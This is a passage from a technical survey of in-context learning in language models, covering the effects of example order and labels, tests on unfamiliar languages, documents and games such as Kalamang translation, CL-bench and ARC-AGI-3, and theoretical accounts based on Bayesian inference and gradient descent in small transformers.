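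Lu and colleagues used this pattern to find good orders without more labeled data. They had the model write new example inputs, discarded the labels it gave them, and had it classify the inputs again under each order. They scored each order by the entropy of the predicted labels across all the inputs, which is high when the model uses all the labels about equally. Choosing the four orders with the highest entropy improved accuracy by 13% in relative terms, averaged over 11 datasets. The method assumes that the true labels are fairly balanced, so it could mislead someone looking for rare complaints in a large pile of mail.

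Larger models gave more consistent results on only some tasks. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but 71.2% on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of example order in newer models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, and in OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. They built ten sets of examples for each task and put each set in ten orders. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 points when the examples changed. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. On mathematics problems, the choice of examples clearly mattered more.

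These differences are far smaller than the worst ones from 2021, although the tasks and the number of demonstrations also differ. They are not just noise, because when Li and colleagues picked the best of 128 orders on one set of classification questions, that order reached 99% of the best possible accuracy on a separate set. But the best order for one mathematics benchmark was only average on another. A user or pre-release tester who gets a poor result from a single order has therefore learned little about what the model can do with those examples.

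### When every example has the same label

A prompt's demonstrations can easily all end up with the same label, because software that retrieves stored examples similar to each new question may return several of the same kind. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested such prompts on six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. The main task was to label descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as dog or cat. When all eight demonstrations carried the label "cat", the models rated "dog" above "cat" for at most 12% of the dog descriptions, and four of the six never did. With balanced labels, they were right 51% to 86% of the time.

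The models may have learned from the demonstrations even when they scored near zero. All eight demonstrations fit the rule "always answer cat", which would score zero because the test counted only dog descriptions. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0% when all eight labels were "cat" and 42% when seven were, which makes sense if a single exception rules out the constant answer. The effect of position is harder to explain this way, because an example should be equally good evidence about the rule wherever it appears. One correct "dog" example placed just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect.

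Liu then labelled the demonstrations with a mix of five nonsense words: foo, bar, vex, nit and orb. Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that models treat the labels they have seen as the only possible answers, and argues that this conflicts with Bayesian accounts of in-context learning. However, a person continuing the same examples would probably write another nonsense word too.

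A test with four real labels also counts against the strict version of Liu's claim. When the demonstrations used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", Llama-3.2-1B still labeled 44% of the dog descriptions correctly, and Qwen3-8B labeled 46% correctly. These models strongly favored labels they had seen but could use others when the labels were ordinary words. That fits Min and colleagues' earlier finding that demonstrations indicate which labels are possible.

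The effect is less predictable in models trained for conversation. When prompted with plain text, two such models showed gaps of 52 to 87 points between balanced and single-label prompts. With the formatting that chat software normally adds, the gap shrank to 18 points for one model and reversed for the other. Liu tried doubling the demonstrations to 16 on only one small model, and it did not help. Hundreds of demonstrations have helped with some other biases, but it is not known whether they would help with this one. Liu's experiments and the earlier label-flipping ones all used models well below the strongest of 2026.

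### When new cases differ from the examples

Most of these experiments drew the demonstrations and the test questions from the same dataset. Users rarely have examples that match their new cases so closely. Wei and colleagues took demonstrations from one collection of film reviews and questions from another, with "foo" and "bar" as labels so that the models had to use the pairs. The percentages correct for four OpenAI models, from smallest to largest, were:

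| Model | Both from SST-2 | Examples from SST-2, questions from Rotten Tomatoes | Examples from Rotten Tomatoes, questions from SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 80 | 54 | 44 |
| text-babbage-001 | 91 | 63 | 61 |
| text-curie-001 | 94 | 90 | 90 |
| text-davinci-001 | 93 | 93 | 92 |

The two smaller models lost 26 to 36 points and scored close to chance. The two larger ones lost at most four, which is within the margin of error for a 100-question test. The larger models seem to have learned a rule about sentiment, while the smaller ones may have relied on features of one collection. But both collections contain film reviews, so the change was mild. A repair shop couldn't infer from this result whether labels taught on complaints about kettles would carry over to complaints about late deliveries.

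### Beyond choosing a label

Experiments with altered labels test a very small part of learning. To follow flipped labels, a model must already be able to judge sentiment. Two labels can be assigned in only two ways, so the demonstrations need to show just whether the labels are flipped. The experiments show that large models can learn this from the demonstrations and act on it, which is much less than learning a procedure.

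Another experiment by Wei and colleagues shows how much the models relied on meanings they already knew. The team kept "foo" and "bar" as labels and swapped the words in the inputs for other words. When they swapped every word, even the largest models did no better than guessing on almost all the datasets. This result shows a limit, but a person would struggle as well, so it doesn't show that the models couldn't learn anything unfamiliar.

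A test with numbers comes closer to a rule that a model could not recognise. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers, and the label depended on a weighted sum with hidden weights a and a hidden threshold t:

label = foo if a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₆x₁₆ > t, otherwise bar

OpenAI's code-davinci-002 beat guessing by 19 points when given 16 examples of each label, while smaller models in its family beat it by no more than 9. The model must have learned something about the rule from the examples, because they contained no words or familiar categories that could have helped. But it learned the rule incompletely, since none of the language models did better than a standard statistical classifier given the same data. All three PaLM models could do the task when each example had eight numbers, and their size made little difference.

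Tasks with longer answers have no simple equivalent of a flipped label. Min and colleagues point out that a researcher would need outputs that are wrong for their inputs but otherwise look like normal answers. They cite one attempt, in which Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh altered the written reasoning in worked examples. Reasoning taken from a different problem hurt performance badly, while wrong equations did less harm than expected. A model may therefore need some parts of an example to be right but not others. In a company's returns procedure, these parts include the order of the steps, the exceptions and the wording of the reply. A model could recognise some of them and learn others from the examples, and a single accuracy score would not show which ones it had learned.

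## Tests on tasks and languages the model has not met

Researchers need tasks that a model could not have learned in pretraining to test whether a context can give it a new ability. They have used a language with almost no presence on the web, languages they enciphered, fictional laws and manuals, random mathematical functions, and games without instructions. The results vary widely. The strongest models of late 2026 work out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person, but in a study from February 2026, the best of ten leading models completed less than a quarter of the study's tasks on unfamiliar documents.

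### Keeping the material out of pretraining

Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers, and very little of it is online. According to the newsletter article *True Zero-shot MT*, it also has no close relative among widely spoken languages, so a model can't handle it well by treating it as a variety of a language in its training data.

A model may have already seen an invented language in training, since some, such as Klingon and Esperanto, have dictionaries and fan sites. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched the pretraining text of an open model, OLMo 2, for passages from 21 invented languages. Among languages with vocabularies borrowed from natural languages, models tended to better translate those that appeared more often in that text. Adding dictionary entries to the prompt raised Qwen3.5-9B's scores by an average of 9.8 points for languages with made-up vocabularies and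 5.1 points for languages with borrowed ones. The entries helped more when the model already knew fewer of the words.

Testers can also write new material or generate it at random. The simplest way to check that a model doesn't already know the material is to set the same tasks without it. When Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with CL-bench, their benchmark of unfamiliar documents, the model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. The result of such a check holds only for the model tested. Newer models may have trained on the Kalamang grammar, for example, because it is a published book.

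A model can be trained on questions similar to those in a test even if the test questions are kept secret. The ARC Prize Foundation makes puzzles in which a solver must find the rule that turns one colored grid into another. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation describes giving Google's Gemini 3 some of these puzzles as numbers, without naming the benchmark or explaining which number stood for which color. The model's reasoning still referred to the correct colors. The foundation concludes that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data.

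### Kalamang from one grammar book

Tanzer and colleagues (2023) created Machine Translation from One Book, a benchmark in which a model translates between English and Kalamang using reference material in its context. The material consists of a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 sentences with translations. The grammar is intended for linguists rather than language learners.

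Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a context window long enough for the whole book. Google found that the model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material, according to Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*. That person was not fluent, so the result does not show that the model matched a fluent speaker. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, add that the learner rated both the model's translations and their own, and may have kept learning from the test sentences. The test had only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy.

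Aycock and colleagues' main objection concerns which part of the book helped. They split it into its translated examples, including word pairs, and its grammatical explanations, then gave each part to a cheaper model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored translations with chrF++, which compares short runs of letters and words with those in a reference translation:

score = 5PR / (4P + R)

P is the share of the model's runs that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's runs that the model produced. On a scale of 0 to 100, the results were:

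| Material in the context | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but they worked as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, though most of that lead disappeared when the team laid out the examples more clearly, with a gloss for each word. A far shorter prompt, with about 800 tokens of material, did better than the book and scored 38.9 for translation into Kalamang. To build it, software retrieved five similar examples for each word in the sentence being translated.

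The explanations alone doubled the score for translation into Kalamang, but Aycock and colleagues suggest that this gain may have come from the Kalamang words in the explanations rather than from the grammar they teach. They fitted a straight line that predicted each prompt's score from the share of the test vocabulary in the prompt, and every prompt fell within the line's margin of error. They conclude that there is no evidence that the model used the explanations effectively for translation.

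Grammatical information helped a little with another task, telling a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with its words out of order. Adding a list of the language's features, such as its word-order rules, to the examples raised accuracy by up to three points. Results for other languages are mixed. In *Back to School* (2024), adding a grammar to the other material lowered the score from 28.1 to 26.5 for Chokwe and from 25.5 to 24.1 for Dinka, but raised it from 22.9 to 26.6 for Chuvash.

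Even if Aycock and colleagues are right about the explanations, the model still learned from the context, since it could translate almost nothing without the material and a fair amount with it. But someone who wants to teach a model a language this way would probably do better to collect translated sentences before writing out rules. The model was also still far from fluent. It scored 65.2 when translating Nepali into English without any material, on sentences that were probably harder.

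### Enciphered languages

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, designed a test to separate explanations from examples. They replaced each letter in French and Latin phrases with another letter or a pair of letters. This made words unrecognizable but kept grammatical endings regular, so a rule for forming plurals still worked. For half of the French items, they also reversed the order of the letters, which turned endings into beginnings. Each of the 1,400 test items had its own cipher.

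OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini received the dictionary entries it needed for each item. In some prompts the researchers added translated examples from a grammar text, and in others the passage of grammar text itself, with its explanations and the same examples. Most test words did not appear in the grammar text, so the model usually had to apply the rule to a new word. A translation counted only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from half marks for a misplaced adjective in the French items and free word order in the Latin ones. When the model reasoned step by step, the percentages correct from English into the enciphered languages were:

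| Type of phrase | Dictionary only | With examples | With grammar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun ("the corals") | 0 | 15 | 66 |
| Plural noun, masculine adjective ("the new games") | 0 | 2.5 | 31 |
| Plural noun, feminine adjective ("the pretty houses") | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Verb ("we would choose") | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Verb and plural noun ("she was admiring the corals") | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Relative clause ("the crosses that we chose") | 0 | 0 | 0 |

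The first row is clear evidence that a model can apply a rule it has read to a word in a language that is new to it. The model did much worse when it had to combine rules. The dictionary listed adjectives in the masculine, so for "the pretty houses" the model had to form the feminine and then the plural, and it almost always failed. Translation into English was easier, and the model averaged 32% across all types of phrase with the grammar text and 23% with the examples.

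The disagreement with the Kalamang study may come largely from the scoring. Because chrF++ gives credit for every matching run of letters, a translation scores quite well if it has the right words, which the examples supply, but the wrong endings. An exact match also requires the right endings, which the rules describe. Marmonier and colleagues also suggest that the Kalamang grammar may have confused the model once its examples were removed.

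The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on worked solutions for French-based languages with other ciphers. Average accuracy when translating into the enciphered languages rose from 9.5% to 62.9%. The model still had to take each language's words and endings from the prompt, so the training had made it better at learning from a grammar text. But accuracy on languages based on Latin stayed near zero. How much a model can learn from its context therefore depends on what kinds of learning the developer has trained it to do.

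Both language studies used small models from 2024. Marmonier and colleagues also gave the model exactly the entries and passages it needed, whereas a user with a whole book would have to find them.

### Unfamiliar documents

CL-bench is closer to what a business might ask of a model. Its 500 contexts include the legal system of a fictional country, a new programming language, product manuals and tables of experimental data. Specialists spent about 20 hours on each context, inventing material, altering real facts or choosing obscure recent sources. The benchmark has 1,899 tasks, about half of which depend on the answers to earlier ones.

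The tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria each, and a model solves a task only if its answer meets all of them. GPT-5.1 grades the answers. Two other models agreed with its judgments more than 90% of the time, and so did people who checked a sample of 100 answers.

In Dou and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 solved the most tasks, 23.7%, and the ten models averaged 17.2%. This is a strict standard. If a model met each criterion independently with probability 0.917, it would solve a typical task with probability

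0.917^16.6 ≈ 0.237

Real criteria are not independent, but the calculation shows that a model can solve only 24% of tasks and still give answers that are mostly right. In one task, the context was a manual for controlling delivery drones, and the user demanded an emergency launch with a command that did not exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command. It then wrote a plan that left out the required request for airspace clearance, the drone's number and the destination, and it met two of the four criteria. A company could not use that plan, although the model had clearly learned something from the manual.

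GPT-5.1 did best when the context stated the rules. It solved more than 40% of tasks that involved applying laws and regulations, but only 18.1% of those in which it had to discover patterns in data or work within a simulated environment. Among its failed answers, 55% ignored something in the context, 62% misapplied something and 35% broke format instructions, and many did more than one of these. A model can learn the subject and still make format errors, so the solving rate understates how much GPT-5.1 learned. More reasoning raised its solving rate only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

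The results site Wizwand lists a slightly higher best score on *CL-bench*, 25.8%. GPT-5.1 is more than a generation behind the strongest models of late 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Functions from pairs of numbers

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of pretraining by drawing functions at random. A function here is a rule that gives one output number for an input of one to four numbers. They showed models between 0 and 49 examples and asked for the output at a new point. For the smoother functions, a formula set how closely the outputs at two points a distance δ apart resemble each other:

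k(δ) = σ² exp(−δ² / 2ℓ)

A larger ℓ makes the function change more slowly, and σ² is the variance of its outputs. The team also tested jagged functions, which are harder to predict. They compared the models with a statistical method set up in advance for the type of function being tested, and with a simple rule that copies the output of the nearest example.

Three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, had lower errors than the copying rule, and their errors generally came close to those of the statistical method as the number of examples grew. The two larger models performed similarly, and both did better than the smallest. Akata and colleagues argue that the models were fitting functions and not just recalling earlier examples.

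The comparison with the copying rule is weaker than it looks. In the settings they report, both the function and the random noise added to it have a variance of 0.001. A model that ignored the examples and always answered with the long-run average, zero, would have an expected squared error of 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. For the copying rule, the figure is

0.004 − 2k(δ)

This is never below 0.002, because k(δ) cannot exceed 0.001. A model could therefore beat the copying rule without learning the function's shape. Results that come close to those of the statistical method are better evidence, but with this much noise a perfect answer is only slightly more accurate than an uninformed one.

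### Games without instructions

In all of these tests, someone else has chosen what goes into the context. In ARC-AGI-3, the model has to gather that information itself by playing games. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to act, watch what changes and work out what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games to differ from existing video games and keeps 110 of the 135 hidden from the public.

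If a typical successful player needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person would score 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

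In March 2026, the best of four leading models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation stops a model after about five times as many actions as a human takes, and finishing a level at that limit would still earn about 4%. The models must therefore have finished very few levels beyond the easy first ones. A strategy supplied by people could make a great difference. Researchers studied three other games and then wrote software around the model, which raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

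Part of the difficulty was memory, because the only examples available are the player's own moves and their results, and a long game produces too many to keep in context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed older parts of the context.

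By September 2026 the effect was larger and the scores were higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning effort on the standard setup, where it carries forward only the notes it writes. On an adapted setup, which preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% at a lower effort and 98.6% at the highest, where it also used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Its notes recorded the rules, positions and plans of each game in a shorthand it had made up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November, but only on the adapted setup.

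The older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles show how learning by acting differs from learning from demonstrations. In those puzzles a model receives a few solved examples and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. ARC Prize lists these percentages for models released in September to November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (solved examples) | ARC-AGI-3 (games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
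| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9 | 72.4 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3 | 2.8 |

Inkling 2 Small does almost as well as Sonnet 5.5 when given examples, but fails almost completely when it has to produce its own. A demonstration shows the model which input matters and what the right output is, while a player has to choose informative actions, notice the results and guess the goal, and a wrong early guess can waste every later move. Some of the gap may come from differences in memory settings, which can't be ruled out because the list does not give the setup for each score. Practice on ARC-AGI-2-style puzzles could also have raised the scores in the first column.

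*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) compared models with people who thought aloud as they played. Both often tested hypotheses, but people explored without a definite hypothesis more often than models did.

Practice on similar games may explain part of the rise from 0.5% to 100%, much as training on enciphered French made GPT-4o-mini better at learning more enciphered French. The models would still have had to discover the rules of each hidden game while playing it. The more serious limit is the games themselves, which are small and fully predictable, each with a definite way to win. ARC Prize acknowledges that they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

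*Continual Learning Bench* uses tasks closer to ordinary work, such as database queries and disease forecasts, grouped in series that share a hidden structure. The top system on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark is Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning, slightly ahead of the same model inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. An elaborate system around the model evidently does not always help with this kind of learning.

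### What a single interaction can teach

There is strong evidence that a user can teach a model words and sentence patterns from a language it does not know, a simple grammatical rule stated in prose, and at least some procedures and regulations from a document. The strongest models can also learn the rules and goal of a small game by playing it.

Nobody has yet shown that one interaction can make a model fluent in a new language. The evidence is also weak that models can combine many new rules at once, follow every detail of a long unfamiliar manual, or find laws in raw observations. But most of the failures were in models that were no longer the strongest by late 2026, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores show how quickly such results can go out of date. A finding that a model cannot learn something from its context applies only to the model, material and method of handling memory that were tested.

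## Theory and small models trained from scratch

A model's weights stay fixed while it reads a context, so if it learns an unfamiliar rule there, it must use mechanisms it acquired during training. Researchers have proposed two main accounts of how this works. In the Bayesian account, the model works out which task the demonstrations probably come from and answers accordingly. In the learning-algorithm account, the model's layers carry out a procedure for fitting a rule to the demonstrations. Researchers have tested both accounts by training small transformers, the network design behind large language models, on synthetic tasks.

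### Weighing possible tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document hangs together. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model that predicts such text well has to work out early on that it is reading a biography. The same skill would let it infer the task that a list of demonstrations has in common. Its prediction is then an average over possible tasks, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

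p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt), summed over tasks

Bayes' rule supplies the weights. The probability of a task is proportional to its prior, which is how common the task was in pretraining, times its likelihood, which is how probable the demonstrations would be if that were the task:

p(task | demonstrations) ∝ p(task) × p(demonstrations | task)

Suppose a prompt pairs countries with cities, and the model considers only two tasks. Naming the capital has a prior of 0.3 and naming the largest city has a prior of 0.7. The demonstration "Australia, Canberra" has a likelihood of 0.9 under the capital task and 0.05 under the largest-city task, which allows for the occasional mistake in a text. Multiplying gives:

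- capital city: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- largest city: 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035

The capital task now has a probability of 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.035), or about 0.89. A second demonstration with the same likelihoods, such as "Turkey, Ankara", would raise it above 0.99. "France, Paris" would leave the probability unchanged because it fits both tasks equally well.

Prompts made of demonstrations differ from ordinary text. A prompt might follow "Albert Einstein was German" with a statement about Mahatma Gandhi, whereas a biography would go on to Einstein's occupation. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still reaches the best possible answer as demonstrations accumulate, provided that each demonstration adds more evidence about the task than the unnatural transitions between demonstrations remove. Longer demonstrations make this condition easier to meet because their inputs also provide evidence about the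 task. The proof assumes that the task appeared in pretraining, so it describes task recognition.

If inputs and format are evidence, demonstrations with random labels can still be useful, as Min and colleagues found. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, make this precise by splitting the average benefit of a context, measured in bits, into three terms:

benefit = information stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss

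Prior repair corrects the model's general expectations about what answers look like. A context can do this by showing the format and the possible labels, even if it contains no information about the answer to the question. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one it could have made from what it stored.

To test their theory, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five artificial "concepts", each a set of probabilities for what follows what. Small transformers trained on these documents became more accurate as the prompt gained more and longer demonstrations. Demonstrations did not help networks trained on documents from a single concept, or on documents whose sequence was random. They also did not help the original network when they came from five new concepts, as expected if it could only choose among the concepts in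 its training documents. The LSTM, an older network design, outperformed every transformer in these tests, so this kind of inference is not unique to transformers.

### Rules that were not in the training data

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, obtained the opposite result with a different kind of task. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights, and no text at all, on sequences of inputs and outputs. Each input x was a list of 20 random numbers, and a hidden list of 20 weights w determined the output:

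y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Every training sequence had a new w. At test time, the network saw examples from another new w and predicted the output for a new input. Its squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero would score about 1. The network was nearly as good as least squares, the standard statistical method, which recovers w exactly from 20 examples because 20 equations determine 20 unknowns.

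Memorizing the training lists cannot explain this accuracy. The network was trained on 32 million hidden lists, but using the closest one to a new w would still give an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained with only 10,000 different lists, the network did about as well on new ones, although the closest stored list would then have given an error of about 0.5. The network must therefore have computed something close to the new rule from the examples. It also remained fairly accurate when outputs were noisy, which never happened in training, and when questions came from a different region than the examples. Other networks in the study learned to infer decision trees and small neural networks.

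This is the clearest case of task learning in the literature, but a limited one, because the network had already learned in training that every sequence followed some weighted sum. It only had to infer the weights from the examples.

### One layer and one step of learning

A network that infers new rules must contain some procedure for doing so, and gradient descent is a natural candidate because developers use it to train networks. It starts with a guess, measures how the error would change if the guess moved slightly, and takes a step in the direction that reduces the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single layer of a simplified transformer can take exactly such a step.

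Take the rule y = wx, with a single unknown weight w, and the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). The question is what y should be when x is 3. With a step size of 0.2 and a starting guess of w = 0, gradient descent on the summed squared error, halved to keep the algebra tidy, gives:

new w = w − 0.2 × Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ = 0 − 0.2 × [(0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2] = 2

The prediction is 2 × 3 = 6.

The other route uses attention, the operation that passes information between positions in the context. Attention scores how well the question matches each example and adds up information from the examples in proportion to their scores. Ordinary attention first turns the scores into shares that sum to one. Linear attention, the simplified version, uses them as they are. Let the score be the example's x times the question's x, let the information be the example's y, and multiply the total by 0.2:

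0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6

Both routes do the same multiplications in a different order. Gradient descent first combines the examples into a weight and then applies the weight to the question, whereas attention applies each example to the question and then combines the results. The attention layer therefore never has to store w = 2 anywhere, and its own weights do not change. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples instead of summing it, so their step size for this case would be 0.4.)

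Additional layers can take more steps. With a step size of 0.1, the first layer would predict only 3. The same layer can also subtract its new predictions for the examples from their outputs, which reduces the outputs from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. A second layer then adds 0.1 × [1 × 3 + 2 × 6] = 1.5 and brings the prediction to 4.5, and more layers would bring it closer to 6.

To test whether training produces a layer that does this, Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear-attention layer on random problems with ten-number inputs and compared it with one step of gradient descent, using the best step size. The two made nearly identical predictions. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights also matched those the researchers had worked out by hand, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer that performed just as well. When the inputs were larger than in training, the layer's predictions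 went wrong in the same way as those of gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one such step.

The match with gradient descent is looser in networks closer to those used in practice. Trained networks with several linear layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, because they had also learned to transform the inputs between steps in a way that speeds up learning. Networks with ordinary attention also resembled gradient descent, but less closely. When each input and its output occupied separate positions, as they do in text, a two-layer network performed only one gradient step, apparently because its first layer joined each input to its output.

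### Better methods in deeper networks

Gradient descent is only one way to fit a rule. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer can also carry out ridge regression, which calculates the best weight directly. With one unknown weight, the formula is:

w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + λ)

The number λ pulls the estimate toward zero, which helps prevent overfitting to noisy data. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the formula gives w = 10 / (5 + λ). With λ = 0, which is ordinary least squares, w is 2 and the prediction for x = 3 is 6. With λ = 1, w is about 1.67 and the prediction is 5.

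Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on problems with eight-number inputs to see which method they would learn. On noiseless data, a 16-layer network agreed closely with least squares and much less with a single gradient step. The networks moved from one textbook method to another as the number of layers and the amount of noise changed, and the largest ones behaved like ideal Bayesian estimators. The researchers also found preliminary signs that the later layers contained the estimated weights, which another small network could read out.

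These results connect the two accounts. Suppose that, before any example, the possible values of w follow a bell curve centred on zero with variance τ², and that the outputs contain noise with variance σ². The Bayesian average over w is then exactly the ridge regression answer with λ = σ²/τ², so a network that carries out ridge regression with this λ is using a learning algorithm to do Bayesian inference. The accounts differ only where the algorithm does not give the Bayesian answer. With the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), one gradient step of size 0.2 overshoots to w = 4 and answers 12 for x = 3, while the Bayesian answer for noise-free data is 6. A single trained layer makes such errors and a deep network mostly avoids them, so which account fits better depends largely on how much computation the network can do.

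Some theory assumes that inference succeeds and derives the consequences. Liu, Tang and Huang (2026), in *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, assume that a model finds the rule under which the demonstrations are most probable. Its expected error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. However, some of the real models that Ou and colleagues tested got worse with more examples.

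### Context as a temporary change of weights

The gradient-descent proofs cover special tasks and simplified layers, but a more general equivalence holds for ordinary transformers. Suppose that part of a layer multiplies a list of numbers a by its weights W, and that adding demonstrations to the prompt changes the list to a + d. The output W(a + d) is exactly what the layer would have produced without the demonstrations if its weights had been W + ΔW, where

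ΔW = W d aᵀ / (aᵀa)

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W d, the demonstrations' contribution. Chlon and Huang extend the idea by rewriting everything a transformer stores about its context as a change to its weights, with step sizes that depend on the question.

This equivalence holds for a context of random words as well as for good demonstrations, and ΔW is different at every position in the text. A context can therefore have the same effect as changed weights for one answer, but the algebra gives no reason to think that the change is useful or resembles what fine-tuning would have produced.

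### How the ability arises and fades in training

Garg and colleagues' network learned new rules, while Xie and colleagues' network failed on new concepts. Among many differences between the experiments, Xie and colleagues trained on five concepts and Garg and colleagues on at least 10,000 rules. Later work suggests that the number of training concepts or rules matters a great deal.

In-context learning also depends on the make-up of the training data. Chan and colleagues (2022) tied it to bursty data, in which an item that is rare overall appears several times in one passage, as a character's name does in a novel. In such data, looking back through the context helps a network. Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks and found a threshold above which networks could handle tasks they had not trained on. Singh and colleagues (2023) found that in-context learning can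 disappear if training continues long enough.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reproduced both the threshold and the fading in three settings: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, fitting weighted sums, and classifying items. It compared each network with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor infers which of the training tasks it has been given, which is task recognition. The generalising predictor allows for every task the researchers could have drawn, so it can learn new ones. Networks trained on few tasks came to behave like the memorising predictor. Networks trained on more tasks first behaved like the generalising predictor and later drifted toward memorising.

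Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorising fits the training data better, but a network has to store every task to do it. In simplified form, their formula for the balance after N steps of training is:

log(odds of memorising) = γN^(1−α) × (accuracy gained by memorising) − (extra complexity of memorising)

Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the accuracy term gains weight and the network switches to memorising the training tasks. With more tasks to store, the switch comes later, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. After the researchers fitted three constants to some of the training runs, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very closely, even in runs not used for fitting. Networks with wider layers memorised more readily, presumably because they can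 store tasks more easily.

It is still unclear whether enough variety in the training tasks makes the ability permanent. Raventós and colleagues reported that, with many tasks, longer training only brings a network closer to the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks slowly drift toward memorising even with many tasks, though under their formula the change can take so long that it never happens in practice.

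*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) examines how two-layer networks predict the next symbol in a sequence. Each sequence is drawn from ten symbols, using a table that gives the probability of each symbol following each other one. A network can make its prediction in two ways. One is to count how often each symbol has followed the current one. If the current symbol is A, and B has followed A in eight of ten earlier cases, B gets a probability of about 0.8. The other is to identify which of its training tables produced the sequence and look up the probabilities there. Identification needs a shorter sequence than counting, but it works only for tables the network has stored, whereas counting works for any table.

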